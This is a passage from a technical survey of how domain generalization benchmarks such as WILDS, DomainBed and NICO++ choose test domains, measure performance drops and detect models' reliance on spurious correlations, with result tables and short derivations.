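The usual measure of a drop, A − C, is much larger than B − C on the first three data sets and smaller on the last two. RxRx1's test batches contain slightly fewer of the difficult U2OS cells, which hides part of the effect of moving to new batches. B − C is the better measure of the shift, but it is probably too low because the mixed model has little data from the test domains and must also fit the training domains.

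This check is less necessary when test domains are selected at random. Koh and colleagues did not run it on iWildCam or Py150 because they expected a random division of many cameras or repositories to produce training and test sets of about equal difficulty. That is true on average, but a random draw of 48 cameras can still be unusual. ERM's accuracy was 62.7% on the 32 randomly drawn validation cameras and 71.6% on the 48 test cameras, partly because the validation cameras took fewer photographs without animals. Macro F1 was higher on the validation cameras, at 37.4 compared with 31.0 on the test cameras.

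#### Why the wheat score is an average

Difficulty is also the reason that GlobalWheat has no worst-case score. Wheat heads are harder to find in some photo sessions than in others, whatever the model has trained on. These are five of the 21 test sessions:

| Session | Mixed model | Official model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa, US, March 2020 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 |
| Maricopa, US, April 2020 | 48.9% | 17.9% | 31.0 |
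| Gatton, Australia, August 2015 | 41.8% | 29.0% | 12.8 |
| Manhattan, Kansas, late May 2017 (flowering) | 73.3% | 48.9% | 24.4 |
| Saskatoon, Canada, June 2018 | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 |

Accuracy is lowest in the March session in Maricopa, where strong contrast and leaves covering the wheat make the task hard even for a model trained on part of that session. The shift reduced accuracy more in the April session. The official model lost 24 points in the Kansas session, but a worst-case score would not reflect this loss because accuracy there was close to the average for all 21 sessions.

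An average handles such differences better than a maximum when the aim is to rank models. Let bₑ be the error rate that a good model trained on domain e would have there. The part of the risk due to the shift is then Rₑ(f) − bₑ. Its mean over domains is the mean of Rₑ(f) minus the mean of bₑ, which is the same for every model. Subtracting the baselines therefore can't change a ranking by average risk, but it can change a ranking by maximum risk because a different domain may become the worst one.

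This argument doesn't rule out a worst-case score for wheat. A designer could use the mixed model's results as rough baselines and report the largest loss caused by the shift, in line with the baseline correction that Arjovsky and colleagues describe. A farmer who needs a minimum level of accuracy would still care about the uncorrected score, since a model that finds 16% of the wheat heads is of little use, whatever the reason it misses the rest.

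### Data sets without a large drop

Koh and colleagues left out several data sets on which a realistic shift did little harm. In one, models identified the kinds of object in photographs taken from cars. A model trained on New York images was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California. A model trained on a mixture of day and night images did slightly better on test images taken outside daytime than on the mixture. David, Kundaje and colleagues note in their slides about the benchmark, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, that such a shift causes no substantial drop if the training set is diverse enough. Sorting Amazon reviews by year also had a small effect, with a loss of at most 1.1 points on the later years.

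On other data sets, the differences were large but had another cause. Koh and colleagues trained a model on records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. When the threshold was set to find 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not help (13.1%), so the problem was not a shortage of such examples. They suggest that biased policing had made the records for some groups noisier.

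A genetics data set shows how the choice of test domain can create or remove a drop in performance. The task was to predict where a protein called MAX attaches to DNA in a cell type that was absent from training. Average precision fell from 68.3 on the training cell types to 45.0 on liver cells. When eight cell types each served in turn as the test domain, the mean fell only from 64.9 to 59.6, a difference Koh and colleagues did not consider significant. Results on single cell types ranged from 38.5 for liver to 69.4 for a colon cancer cell line.

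Koh and colleagues rejected the liver test partly because cell types varied so much that they were wary of drawing conclusions from a single type. Much the same objection applies to Camelyon17, which they kept, because its two held-out hospitals gave very different results and only one of them counts towards the official score.

WILDS only includes data sets with a large performance drop, so it can't be used to estimate how often a new hospital, city or year harms a model. Drawing test domains at random within a data set doesn't remove this bias. The 48 test cameras in iWildCam are a fair sample of its 323 cameras, but iWildCam is in the benchmark because ERM did badly on new cameras.

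The selection should also make ERM look worse than it would on a random collection of data sets, since data sets qualified based on ERM's drop in performance. ERM nevertheless had the highest official score on eight of the ten. The exceptions were CivilComments, where all three specialized methods beat it, and iWildCam, where CORAL led by 1.8 points. However, the tuning favoured ERM. Koh and colleagues generally tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, so a method that needs different settings may have performed below its best.

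### Later scores on the same test sets

According to the WILDS website, a second version added unlabelled data to eight of the data sets but left the labelled data and the metrics unchanged, so later results are easy to compare with the original ones.

The official score on Camelyon17 has risen substantially. In Wizwand's list of published results, *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)*, the top entry is 91.4%, from October 2022, for a method that combines several specialized models into one. A version of ARM reached 87.2%, but it adapts the model to each batch of unlabelled test images, so it uses information about the new hospital that ordinary domain generalization doesn't allow. Pretraining may have as large an effect as any of these methods, since Ye and colleagues' pretrained network did even better at this hospital.

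The same list includes Fish, a method that favours training steps which help all the training domains at once. Fish scored 79.5% at the test hospital, compared with 73.3% for ERM. At the validation hospital, ERM scored higher, with 84.3% to Fish's 82.5%, according to Wizwand's *Tumor Detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (val)*. A researcher who judged methods by the validation hospital would have underrated Fish and overrated CORAL.

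In December 2022, FLYP, a way of fine-tuning large pretrained models, reached a macro F1 of 46.0 on iWildCam's unseen cameras, up from ERM's original 31.0. This is the highest entry in Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. Plain ERM with a large network of the same type scored 41.4, so the bigger network and its pretraining may account for about two-thirds of the improvement.

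These gains are in a score that averages over species and pools all the cameras, so they could come entirely from cameras on which models already did well. In the quantile results of Eastwood and colleagues, two models had nearly equal accuracy on iWildCam but very different losses on the worst camera. WILDS records which camera took each photograph, so researchers could check where the gains came from by calculating a score for each of the 48 test cameras from the predictions they already have.

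## How DomainBed and its successors hold out domains

WILDS fixes the test domains of each data set in advance, so its designers had to decide which domains to hold out. DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in the same year, holds out every domain in turn. It covers seven image classification data sets:

| Data set | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 levels of agreement between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
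| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | 4 existing photo collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife camera locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

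For each data set and each of nine algorithms, the protocol is as follows:

1. Hold out one domain and train 20 models on the others, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters.
2. Use a selection rule to choose one of the 20, and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
3. Do the same with every other domain held out, and average the accuracies.
4. Repeat everything three times with fresh random choices, so that the margin of error includes luck in the hyperparameter search.

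DomainBed has three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on spare examples from the training domains. This makes sense if the test domain resembles them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains extra models for each hyperparameter setting, each without one of the training domains, and tests them on the missing domain. The setting with the best average wins. This assumes a meta-distribution and a goal of good average performance.
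- Oracle selection uses data from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm incomplete unless it comes with a selection rule, because choosing hyperparameters also requires assumptions about the test domain. They trained 45,900 networks for their experiments.

### The tie between ERM and the specialized algorithms

The table shows mean accuracy over the seven data sets.

| Method | What it does | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Oracle |
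|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimizes average loss | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | Looks for stable relations to the label | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the hardest training domain | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images from two domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | Simulates a move to a new domain during training | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
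| CORAL | Aligns feature statistics across domains | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | Aligns whole feature distributions | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | Removes features that reveal the domain | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | Does the same within each class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, including PACS (85.7% versus 84.5%) and OfficeHome (67.5% versus 65.5%). They attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied image augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the same techniques might improve some competing methods.

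Colored MNIST strongly affects these averages. MMD has the highest average under both cross-validation and the oracle rule, but without Colored MNIST it would trail ERM by about 0.3 points under each. Colored MNIST also accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM loses when cross-validation replaces training-domain validation. With the 90% domain held out, cross-validation trains a model on the 80% domain and tests it on the 10% domain, then swaps the two. A model that learns colour from either domain fails on the other, so cross-validation gives higher scores to settings under which a model learns almost nothing and guesses. This is probably why ERM scored only 46.0% on the 90% domain, compared with 72.7% under training-domain validation.

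### What the mean conceals on PACS and Terra Incognita

A data set's mean can also hide large differences between held-out domains. The next table compares each method's mean with its lowest score on any held-out domain, using training-domain validation.

| Method | PACS: mean | PACS: lowest | Terra Incognita: mean | Terra Incognita: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7% | 77.9% (cartoons) | 47.2% | 37.6% (L46) |
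| IRM | 84.4% | 77.6% (cartoons) | 47.9% | 38.1% (L46) |
| GroupDRO | 84.1% | 72.1% (sketches) | 47.0% | 40.1% (L38) |
| Mixup | 84.3% | 76.5% (sketches) | 48.9% | 35.2% (L46) |
| MLDG | 84.8% | 74.4% (sketches) | 46.1% | 36.3% (L46) |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 79.2% (cartoons) | 46.4% | 38.7% (L46) |
| MMD | 85.0% | 78.1% (sketches) | 49.3% | 40.3% (L46) |
| DANN | 84.6% | 75.2% (sketches) | 48.4% | 40.6% (L46) |
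| C-DANN | 82.8% | 71.8% (sketches) | 47.6% | 38.8% (L46) |

On PACS, all nine methods scored between 96.7% and 98.0% on photographs, so photographs barely separate the methods and mainly raise their averages. Scores on sketches ranged from 71.8% to 79.4%. The average scores of IRM and GroupDRO differed by only 0.3 points, but their sketch scores differed by 6.4 points. GroupDRO gives extra weight to hard training domains, which doesn't help with sketches when they are held out of training.

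On Terra Incognita, Mixup had the second-highest mean but the lowest minimum. Compared with ERM, it gained 9.8 points at location L100 and lost 2.4 at L46, ERM's worst location. GroupDRO had almost the same mean as ERM but scored 5.4 points higher at L46.

With only three repetitions, some of these differences may be due to chance. Mixup beat ERM at L100 and lost to it at L46 under all three selection rules, but the rules aren't independent checks because they compare the same hyperparameter settings. GroupDRO's advantage at L46 is less reliable, because it scored 1.7 points below ERM there under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.

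### Testing on every domain in the collection

Leave-one-domain-out testing holds out each domain in turn, so the designer doesn't have to choose between a random test domain and a hard one. Each model also trains on all the other domains, which is the most varied training data the collection allows. In a collection of four, however, the hardest domain counts for only a quarter of the mean.

Holding out domains can't make up for a small or arbitrary collection of them. DomainBed's data sets have between three and six domains, and some seem to have been assembled for convenience. VLCS, for example, combines four existing collections of photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that some of the tasks are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggest images from different hospitals or driving data from different cities as better options.

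The published margins of error don't reflect how few domains there are. ERM's mean on Terra Incognita is 47.2% with a standard error of 0.4 points, which measures only the variation between repeated training runs on the same four locations. Its scores at those locations were 50.8%, 42.5%, 57.9% and 37.6%. If the locations were a random sample of places where people put wildlife cameras, the standard error of the mean would be about 4.5 points. Comparing two methods location by location removes some of this variation, but Mixup's lead of 1.7 points over ERM would still have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The lowest of four scores is even less reliable as an estimate of the worst case outside the collection, a problem that Hwang and colleagues' worst+gap measure is meant to address.

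### Too few training domains as an explanation of the tie

A small collection of domains also limits what any algorithm can learn. Wang, Wu and Zhang offer this as an explanation for the disappointing results on DomainBed in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*. Their proof uses an artificial problem in which all domains share the same m inputs but may label them differently. The learner sees E randomly drawn training domains, with unlimited data from each, and wants low average error over all domains. To achieve this, it must learn which label is more common across domains for each input. Each training domain provides only one random draw of an input's label, however many examples it supplies.

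For any learning algorithm, there is then some distribution of domains on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

c · min{(m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E)},

where c is a fixed constant and h is the minimum strength of the coins' bias. When h is small, the square root applies, and halving the bound takes four times as many training domains. More data from the same domains doesn't help.

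The theorem doesn't determine how many domains a real benchmark needs, because c is unspecified and real domains may be much easier than the worst case. It also assumes at least as many training domains as the VC dimension of the model class, a measure of its flexibility. A neural network's VC dimension is far larger than the two to five training domains in DomainBed. Wang and colleagues suggest that with fewer domains the unavoidable error may be even larger.

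They also ran an experiment on Colored MNIST. For each training domain, they chose a random level of agreement between colour and label, from 0% to 100%. They tested on a domain with 50% agreement, where colour does not help predict the label.

| Training domains | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Mixup | MLDG | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.1% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% | 72.8% |
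| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 74.4% |

Adding domains raised every method's accuracy, but ERM still did as well as the best of them. The experiment therefore supports the view that too few domains are a reason for low accuracy, but gives much less support to the view that they are a reason ERM ties with the best methods. The set-up does suit ERM, because colour agrees with the label only about half the time across many such domains. Scores were also near 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone, which leaves little room for one method to outperform the others.

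Each domain supplied about 7,000 images, so the runs with more domains also had more training data. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) kept the total training data fixed on a version of MNIST with both colours and rotations. As they added domains, CORAL's accuracy rose to 72.0% and then fell to 69.4%. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. They argue that making features match across all domains becomes more restrictive with every domain added, until it removes useful information. Their method, MESSI, aligns only some domains with each other, and its accuracy fell by just 1.9 points from its peak of 75.3%.

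How much adding a domain helps thus depends on the algorithm. It also depends on which domain is added, as in Salaudeen and Koyejo's experiments with a fourth domain. A separate explanation for the tie is that many of these benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that shortcuts learned in training still help on their test domains.

### NICO++ and several test domains at once

In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues call leave-one-domain-out testing a compromise forced by the small number of domains. Their data set contains about 232,400 photographs in 80 categories. All categories share ten domains, such as autumn, rock, water and dim light, and each category has ten more of its own. Six of the shared domains were public when they ran their tests.

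Zhang and colleagues propose two measures for judging a benchmark. Covariate shift is the difference between the images in the training and test domains, and concept shift is the difference in how images map to labels. In the simplest case, with densities p and q for training and test images,

covariate shift = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx,

and concept shift is the probability that the labelling rules of the two domains disagree about an image. That probability may differ between training and test images, so it has a smaller value, C₁, and a larger one, C₂. If V is the covariate shift, then

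test error ≤ training error + V + C₁,

test error ≥ C₂ − V − training error.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes it demanding, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable. The table gives their estimates and how many points ERM gained when they used test-domain data to select the model.

| Data set | Images | Covariate shift | Concept shift (C₂) | ERM's gain from oracle selection |
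|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 0.325 | 0.537 | 2.66 |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 0.256 | 0.523 | 3.59 |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 0.238 | 0.505 | 0.81 |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 0.302 | 0.612 | 0.46 |
| NICO++ (six public domains) | 88,866 | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.39 |

The concept shift estimates are hard to take literally. The values for PACS imply that a model with no training error would misclassify at least 21% of test images, but ERM's average error on PACS in DomainBed was 14%. The estimates are probably too high because Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling rules with models trained on different domains. Two such models can disagree about a sketch of a dog because one was not trained on sketches, even though people would agree on its label.

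The NICO++ paper attributes the data set's small gain from oracle selection to its low concept shift. The data set's large size may be a better explanation, because DomainNet has the highest estimated concept shift in the table and almost as small a gain. Scores on large data sets vary less from run to run, so oracle selection gains less from picking models that scored well by chance.

For standard testing, Zhang and colleagues hold out two of the six public domains at a time and train each model on the other four. ERM averaged 77.4%, with 82.3% on grass and 71.0% on water. The best of the 20 methods, an ensemble called EoA, averaged 79.2%, but CORAL was slightly better on water (73.2% against 72.8%). A model also trained on images from the test domains averaged 89.3%, 10.1 points higher than EoA.

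Zhang and colleagues also report the standard deviation of accuracy across test domains, on the grounds that a model should be reliable everywhere. However, a less accurate model can have a smaller standard deviation. AdaClust's was smaller than ERM's (4.24 against 4.39), yet ERM was more accurate on all six domains. Each standard deviation also combines scores from three separately trained models, because each model was tested on at most two domains.

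### How knowledge of the test domain leaks in

Holding out two domains together has another benefit, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured. DomainBed's rules discourage researchers from tuning on the test domain but can't rule it out. Someone who reports results with training-domain validation may have narrowed the hyperparameter search beforehand after seeing test results. If one model has to work on several test domains, such tuning gains less. Write aₖ(s) for the accuracy on test domain k with setting s. Then

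maxₛ meanₖ aₖ(s) ≤ meanₖ maxₛ aₖ(s).

One setting chosen for all three domains can't score higher on average than three settings, each chosen for its own domain. Yu and colleagues trained on three domains, tested on three others, and compared oracle selection with validation on the training domains. The table shows the gain from oracle selection in percentage points.

| Test domains | Chosen for one domain | Chosen for two | Chosen for three |
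|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The gain shrank by 35% to 79%. In absolute terms it was never much above a percentage point, but leads over ERM in DomainBed are often smaller than that.

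Pretraining is a second source of leakage. Most researchers start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and several benchmarks use photographs as a test domain. Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by training with ERM in two ways, fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, and linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer. If linear probing does just as well, the training domains have added little to the pretrained features.

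On OfficeHome, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the two were about equal on photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but fine-tuning did far better on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%). Linear probing generally did relatively better on test domains that looked more like ImageNet. This shows that the pretrained features were already sufficient for some test domains, but it doesn't show that ImageNet contains the same pictures.

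#### Reordered leaderboards

Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised network, fine-tuning beat linear probing on OfficeHome by 57.3% to 43.4%. They then ranked ten algorithms on five data sets. They tested each model on two domains for DomainNet and NICO++, but kept leave-one-domain-out testing for the other three data sets because those have only four domains each.

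SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, ranked first before and after the changes. RSC rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which makes gradients vary similarly across domains, fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with MoCo-v3, a newer self-supervised network. SagNet fell from fourth to ninth with both networks. ERM stayed in the middle, at sixth and fifth.

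These new rankings are also fragile. With MoCo-v3, the methods in second to sixth place lie within about 0.2 points of each other. Yu and colleagues also took the old scores from other researchers' experiments and changed the tuning budget, so the reordering may have several causes. To support self-supervised pretraining, they report that its rankings correlate with those from training from scratch at 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.26 for supervised pretraining. With ten algorithms, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

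Weaker pretraining also makes a benchmark less realistic, since people who deploy models normally want the strongest pretrained network available. Yu and colleagues accept this for anyone who only wants the best test accuracy, but their protocol is meant to isolate what an algorithm learns from the training domains.

### Splitting the test data by what pretraining covers

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, keep the strong pretraining and divide the test data instead. They use a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, pretrained on about 400 million pairs from the web. Their procedure has four steps:

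1. Before any fine-tuning, measure how similar the model's representation of each image is to its representation of a caption with the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Discard images that score below 0.15, because many have wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contain the name of the class as text.
3. Call the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they score above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they score lower.
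4. Train on the original data with one domain held out, and score the two kinds of test image separately.

The table shows mean accuracy over five DomainBed data sets. CLIPood and MIRO keep the model close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages the model's weights during training. The last row shows the accuracy of a model trained on data from all domains, including the test domain.

| Method | All test images | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
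|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO + MPA | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning on the training domains with ERM made the model perform worse than before, even on images that pretraining had covered well. CLIPood's small lead over MIRO + MPA disappears on out-of-pretraining images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and gain little transferable knowledge from the training domains.

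CLIPood loses almost 28 points on out-of-pretraining images, partly because these images are harder, since the model trained on all domains also loses 15 points on them. CLIPood trails that model by 6.3 points on in-pretraining images and by 18.7 on out-of-pretraining images. Much of the 18.7-point gap comes from Terra Incognita, where CLIPood scores 19.9% and the model trained on all domains scores 83.2%. Without Terra Incognita, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points, a smaller but still clear difference.

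The way the split was made also favours a large drop. Teterwak and colleagues set the threshold at 0.21, where the accuracy of existing methods begins to climb, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat subjective. The split depends on one pretrained model, much as adversarial filtering depends on a reference model. Different images may be difficult for another pretrained model, so the split is best suited to comparing methods that start from the same one.

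### Current practice

Papers still report leave-one-domain-out averages in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues tested MESSI on PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, holding out one domain per model and using training-domain validation and three random seeds. MESSI averaged 66.2%, compared with 64.2% for the best competitor built on the same pretrained network and 61.9% for ERM. The data sets have also stayed much the same. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) evaluated a new optimizer on those four data sets and VLCS.

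The main results table for MESSI reports one mean per data set, and an appendix lists the accuracy on each held-out domain. The mean alone doesn't show whether MESSI's lead over ERM on PACS, 90.9% to 86.2%, comes from similar gains on all four styles or a gain of almost 19 points on just one.

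## Why pooled test scores can hide reliance on spurious correlations

An average over held-out domains can hide a failure in one of them. Each domain's score is itself an average over examples, so it can hide a failure on some of those examples. A shortcut that works on most images from a new hospital raises the model's score there even if it misleads the model on the other images.

### Accuracy on the line

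Some researchers have concluded from pooled scores that such shortcuts seldom do harm. Much of the evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy against its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. For most of the shifts they studied, the points lay close to a rising line, so models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line.

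The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 61%.

The table shows how well a line fits some of the results, measured by R² on the probit scale.

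| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, early years | FMoW, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

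Models usually lose accuracy on the new data, but the loss is predictable because accuracy there is roughly a linear function of accuracy on the original test distribution. On CIFAR-10, longer training, more data of the same kind and different hyperparameters moved models along this line. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW also follows a line, so taking the minimum over known groups doesn't necessarily break the pattern.

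Camelyon17 was an exception. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines occur. The inputs have d dimensions and form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label. In the new domain, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their spread σ changes by a factor γ, and their centres also move by an amount β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

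|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses. All classifiers then lie near a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has about 82% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% has about 95%.

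The proof depends on the direction being random. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses it, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be far from linear. A designer who picks a domain because current models fail there makes a similar choice, so randomly chosen and deliberately hard test domains may well produce different patterns.

If shortcuts often raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, one would expect some plots of OOD against ID accuracy to slope downwards. Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off in a large 2022 study, and advised people who want robust models to concentrate on reducing ID error. Miller and colleagues were more cautious, writing that better ID performance reliably brought better OOD performance but might not be the only or best way to achieve it.

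### Falling lines among more varied models

Earlier studies may have missed trade-offs because the models they compared were too similar. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested this on Camelyon17:

1. They took ten networks that the WILDS designers had trained with different random seeds, and froze everything except the last layer.
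2. They retrained each last layer with ten new seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data (epochs). This gave 1,000 ERM classifiers.
3. They repeated the retraining with 24 classifiers side by side and a penalty for similarity, which is high when two classifiers respond to the same changes in the network's features. This gave 24,000 more classifiers.

In nearly all of the ten networks, more epochs of ordinary training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The penalized classifiers covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, the points formed a vertical line and the trade-off was no longer visible, although the data set was the same.

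Teney and colleagues also found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets. One was Waterbirds, where the background helps a model guess the type of bird in training. On that data set, the epoch with the best ID accuracy tended to differ from the one with the best OOD accuracy. Training-domain validation, one of DomainBed's selection rules, would keep the epoch with the best ID accuracy. Benchmarks that use this rule can therefore miss any method whose benefits require giving up some ID accuracy.

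These results show that trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy occur, but not how often, which Teney and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate. The ERM classifiers for Camelyon17 differed only slightly in ID accuracy, and the clearest patterns came from a penalty on the last layer alone. Teney and colleagues also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments, so better methods need not have the same trade-off.

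### When a test domain exposes a shortcut

A rising line may also mean that the benchmark lacks the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks have this problem, and call them misspecified. (Teney and colleagues use the same word for a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy.) In a suitable test, the non-causal correlations in the training data must either reverse in the test domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. Three of the four researchers had described this condition in a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*.

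Colored MNIST shows how much weaker. Suppose that all models read digits perfectly but differ in how often they follow colour when colour and shape disagree. If a model does so on a share w of those images, its accuracy in a domain where colour agrees with the label in a share b of images is

0.75 + w(b − 0.75).

In an even mix of the usual training domains, b is 0.85, so models that rely more on colour have higher ID accuracy. The table shows how three such models perform in different test domains.

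| Colour's agreement with the label in the test domain | Shape only (ID accuracy 75%) | Half and half (ID 80%) | Colour only (ID 85%) | Trend as ID accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% | Rising |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | Flat |
| 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% | Falling |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% | Falling |

In the first row, the correlation has weakened from 85% to 80%, but relying on colour still improves accuracy, so the model that relies on it most would score highest on a benchmark with this test domain. In the third row, colour still matches the label more often than not, but relying on it lowers accuracy. A test domain exposes the shortcut when colour predicts the label less reliably than shape does, even if the correlation hasn't reversed.

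This conflicts with a rising line only if the models differ in how much they use the shortcut. Suppose instead that they all follow colour half the time when it disagrees with their reading of the digit, and that they differ in how well they read digits. A model whose reading matches the label 65% of the time scores 75% on the training mix and 37.5% in the reversed domain. One whose reading matches 75% of the time scores 80% and 42.5%. OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, even though following colour puts each model's accuracy in the reversed domain about 30 points below that of its digit reading alone. A rising line is thus some evidence that a benchmark doesn't penalize shortcuts, but a narrow choice of models can also produce one.

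A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can have more than one cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can produce one, and that larger data sets don't fix this and may make it worse.

#### Which benchmarks qualify

According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and their co-authors examined data sets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in many of the image data sets. They also found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments, a text data set.

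The reversed domain of Colored MNIST clearly qualifies as a test of reliance on colour. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) groups Colored MNIST with Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, as data sets with simple spurious signals that shift strongly. It contrasts them with the subtler, many-feature shifts typical of DomainBed. By the same standard, FMoW is a poor test for shortcuts, because its results fall almost perfectly on a rising line.

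Studies disagree about how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are related on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear trend, Teney and colleagues found negative correlations, and a later study of 944 models found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 at the two hospitals kept out of training. The result depends on which models are compared.

Even a suitable shift doesn't guarantee large differences between methods. In one version of Colored MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* compares ERM with a network trained on grey images. ERM trailed by 13 points with 500 training examples (69% versus 82%), but by only 3 points with 2,000 (90% versus 93%).

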